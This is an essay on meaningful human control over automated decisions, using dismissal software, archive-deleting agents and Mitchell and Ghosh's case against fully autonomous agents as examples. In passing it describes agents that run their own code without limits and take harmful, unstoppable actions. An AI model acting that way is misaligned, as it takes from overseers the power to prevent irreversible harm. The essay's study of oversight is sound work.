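California's ban on relying solely on software applies even if the software makes fewer mistakes than managers do. One justification is accountability. A manager can explain why she dismissed someone and can lose her own job if her reasons were bad. Software can't bear such consequences. But this justification works only if the manager really could have decided otherwise. If she signs whatever the system recommends, her involvement adds little accountability.

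Another argument for keeping some decisions with people is that those affected deserve an answer from a person who has the power to change the outcome. An employee facing dismissal can tell a manager something that nobody recorded, ask for reasons, or argue that the rule itself is unfair. A language model can now read such an explanation too, so the argument can't depend only on what software can process. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, which supports the argument, although people's feelings may change as such systems become familiar.

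The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a broader idea of what people should keep in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

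A person doesn't have to approve every action to meet these conditions. Suppose a program deletes an archive only after verifying a second copy. It responds to the relevant reason, that the company mustn't lose its only copy, and the engineer who installed it can understand it and answer for it. If the administrator instead approves a command whose effects she can't see, a person has consented but neither condition is clearly met. The definition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. An employer may want to cut costs while an employee wants a fair hearing, and the tracking condition doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

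Mitchell and Ghosh argued for keeping control over AI agents in an earlier paper with two colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how much control the user gives up, and argue that the risks to people grow with each step. At the top are agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. The paper concludes that nobody should build these agents, because they could take harmful actions that no one foresaw or could stop.

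This is a stronger argument for fixed limits than for approving every action. An agent whose account can't delete archives is not fully autonomous in this sense, even if it works all night without asking anyone. Returning some control to a person doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, since a tired reviewer may stop very little. The argument is most convincing for severe, irreversible harm, where people can't learn from the first failure.

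One argument against reserving decisions for people is that the additional errors harm someone. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Suppose a company handles 1,000 disciplinary cases a year, in which its managers would wrongly dismiss 50 people and its software would wrongly dismiss 30. If managers make the decisions, 20 more people lose their jobs unfairly, and they might not think that having a human decide justified the extra errors.

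This objection is strongest when everyone agrees on what counts as a correct decision. When an aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground and the pilot is unconscious, nobody gains from waiting for a human judgement. Dismissal is different because the software's accuracy may refer only to something easy to measure, such as absences. The software may predict absences very well and still not determine whether dismissing someone for them would be fair. The comparison between 50 and 30 would then leave out fairness.

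The company may also be able to use the software and still give people a hearing. A manager could hear each employee before a dismissal takes effect, with the power to block the dismissal but not to dismiss anyone the software has cleared. If she blocks 12 of the software's 30 wrongful dismissals, 18 people lose their jobs unfairly, fewer than if either the managers or the software decided alone. She may also block some justified dismissals. But she can't add wrongful ones, whereas judges who can override software in both directions can detain people it would have released.
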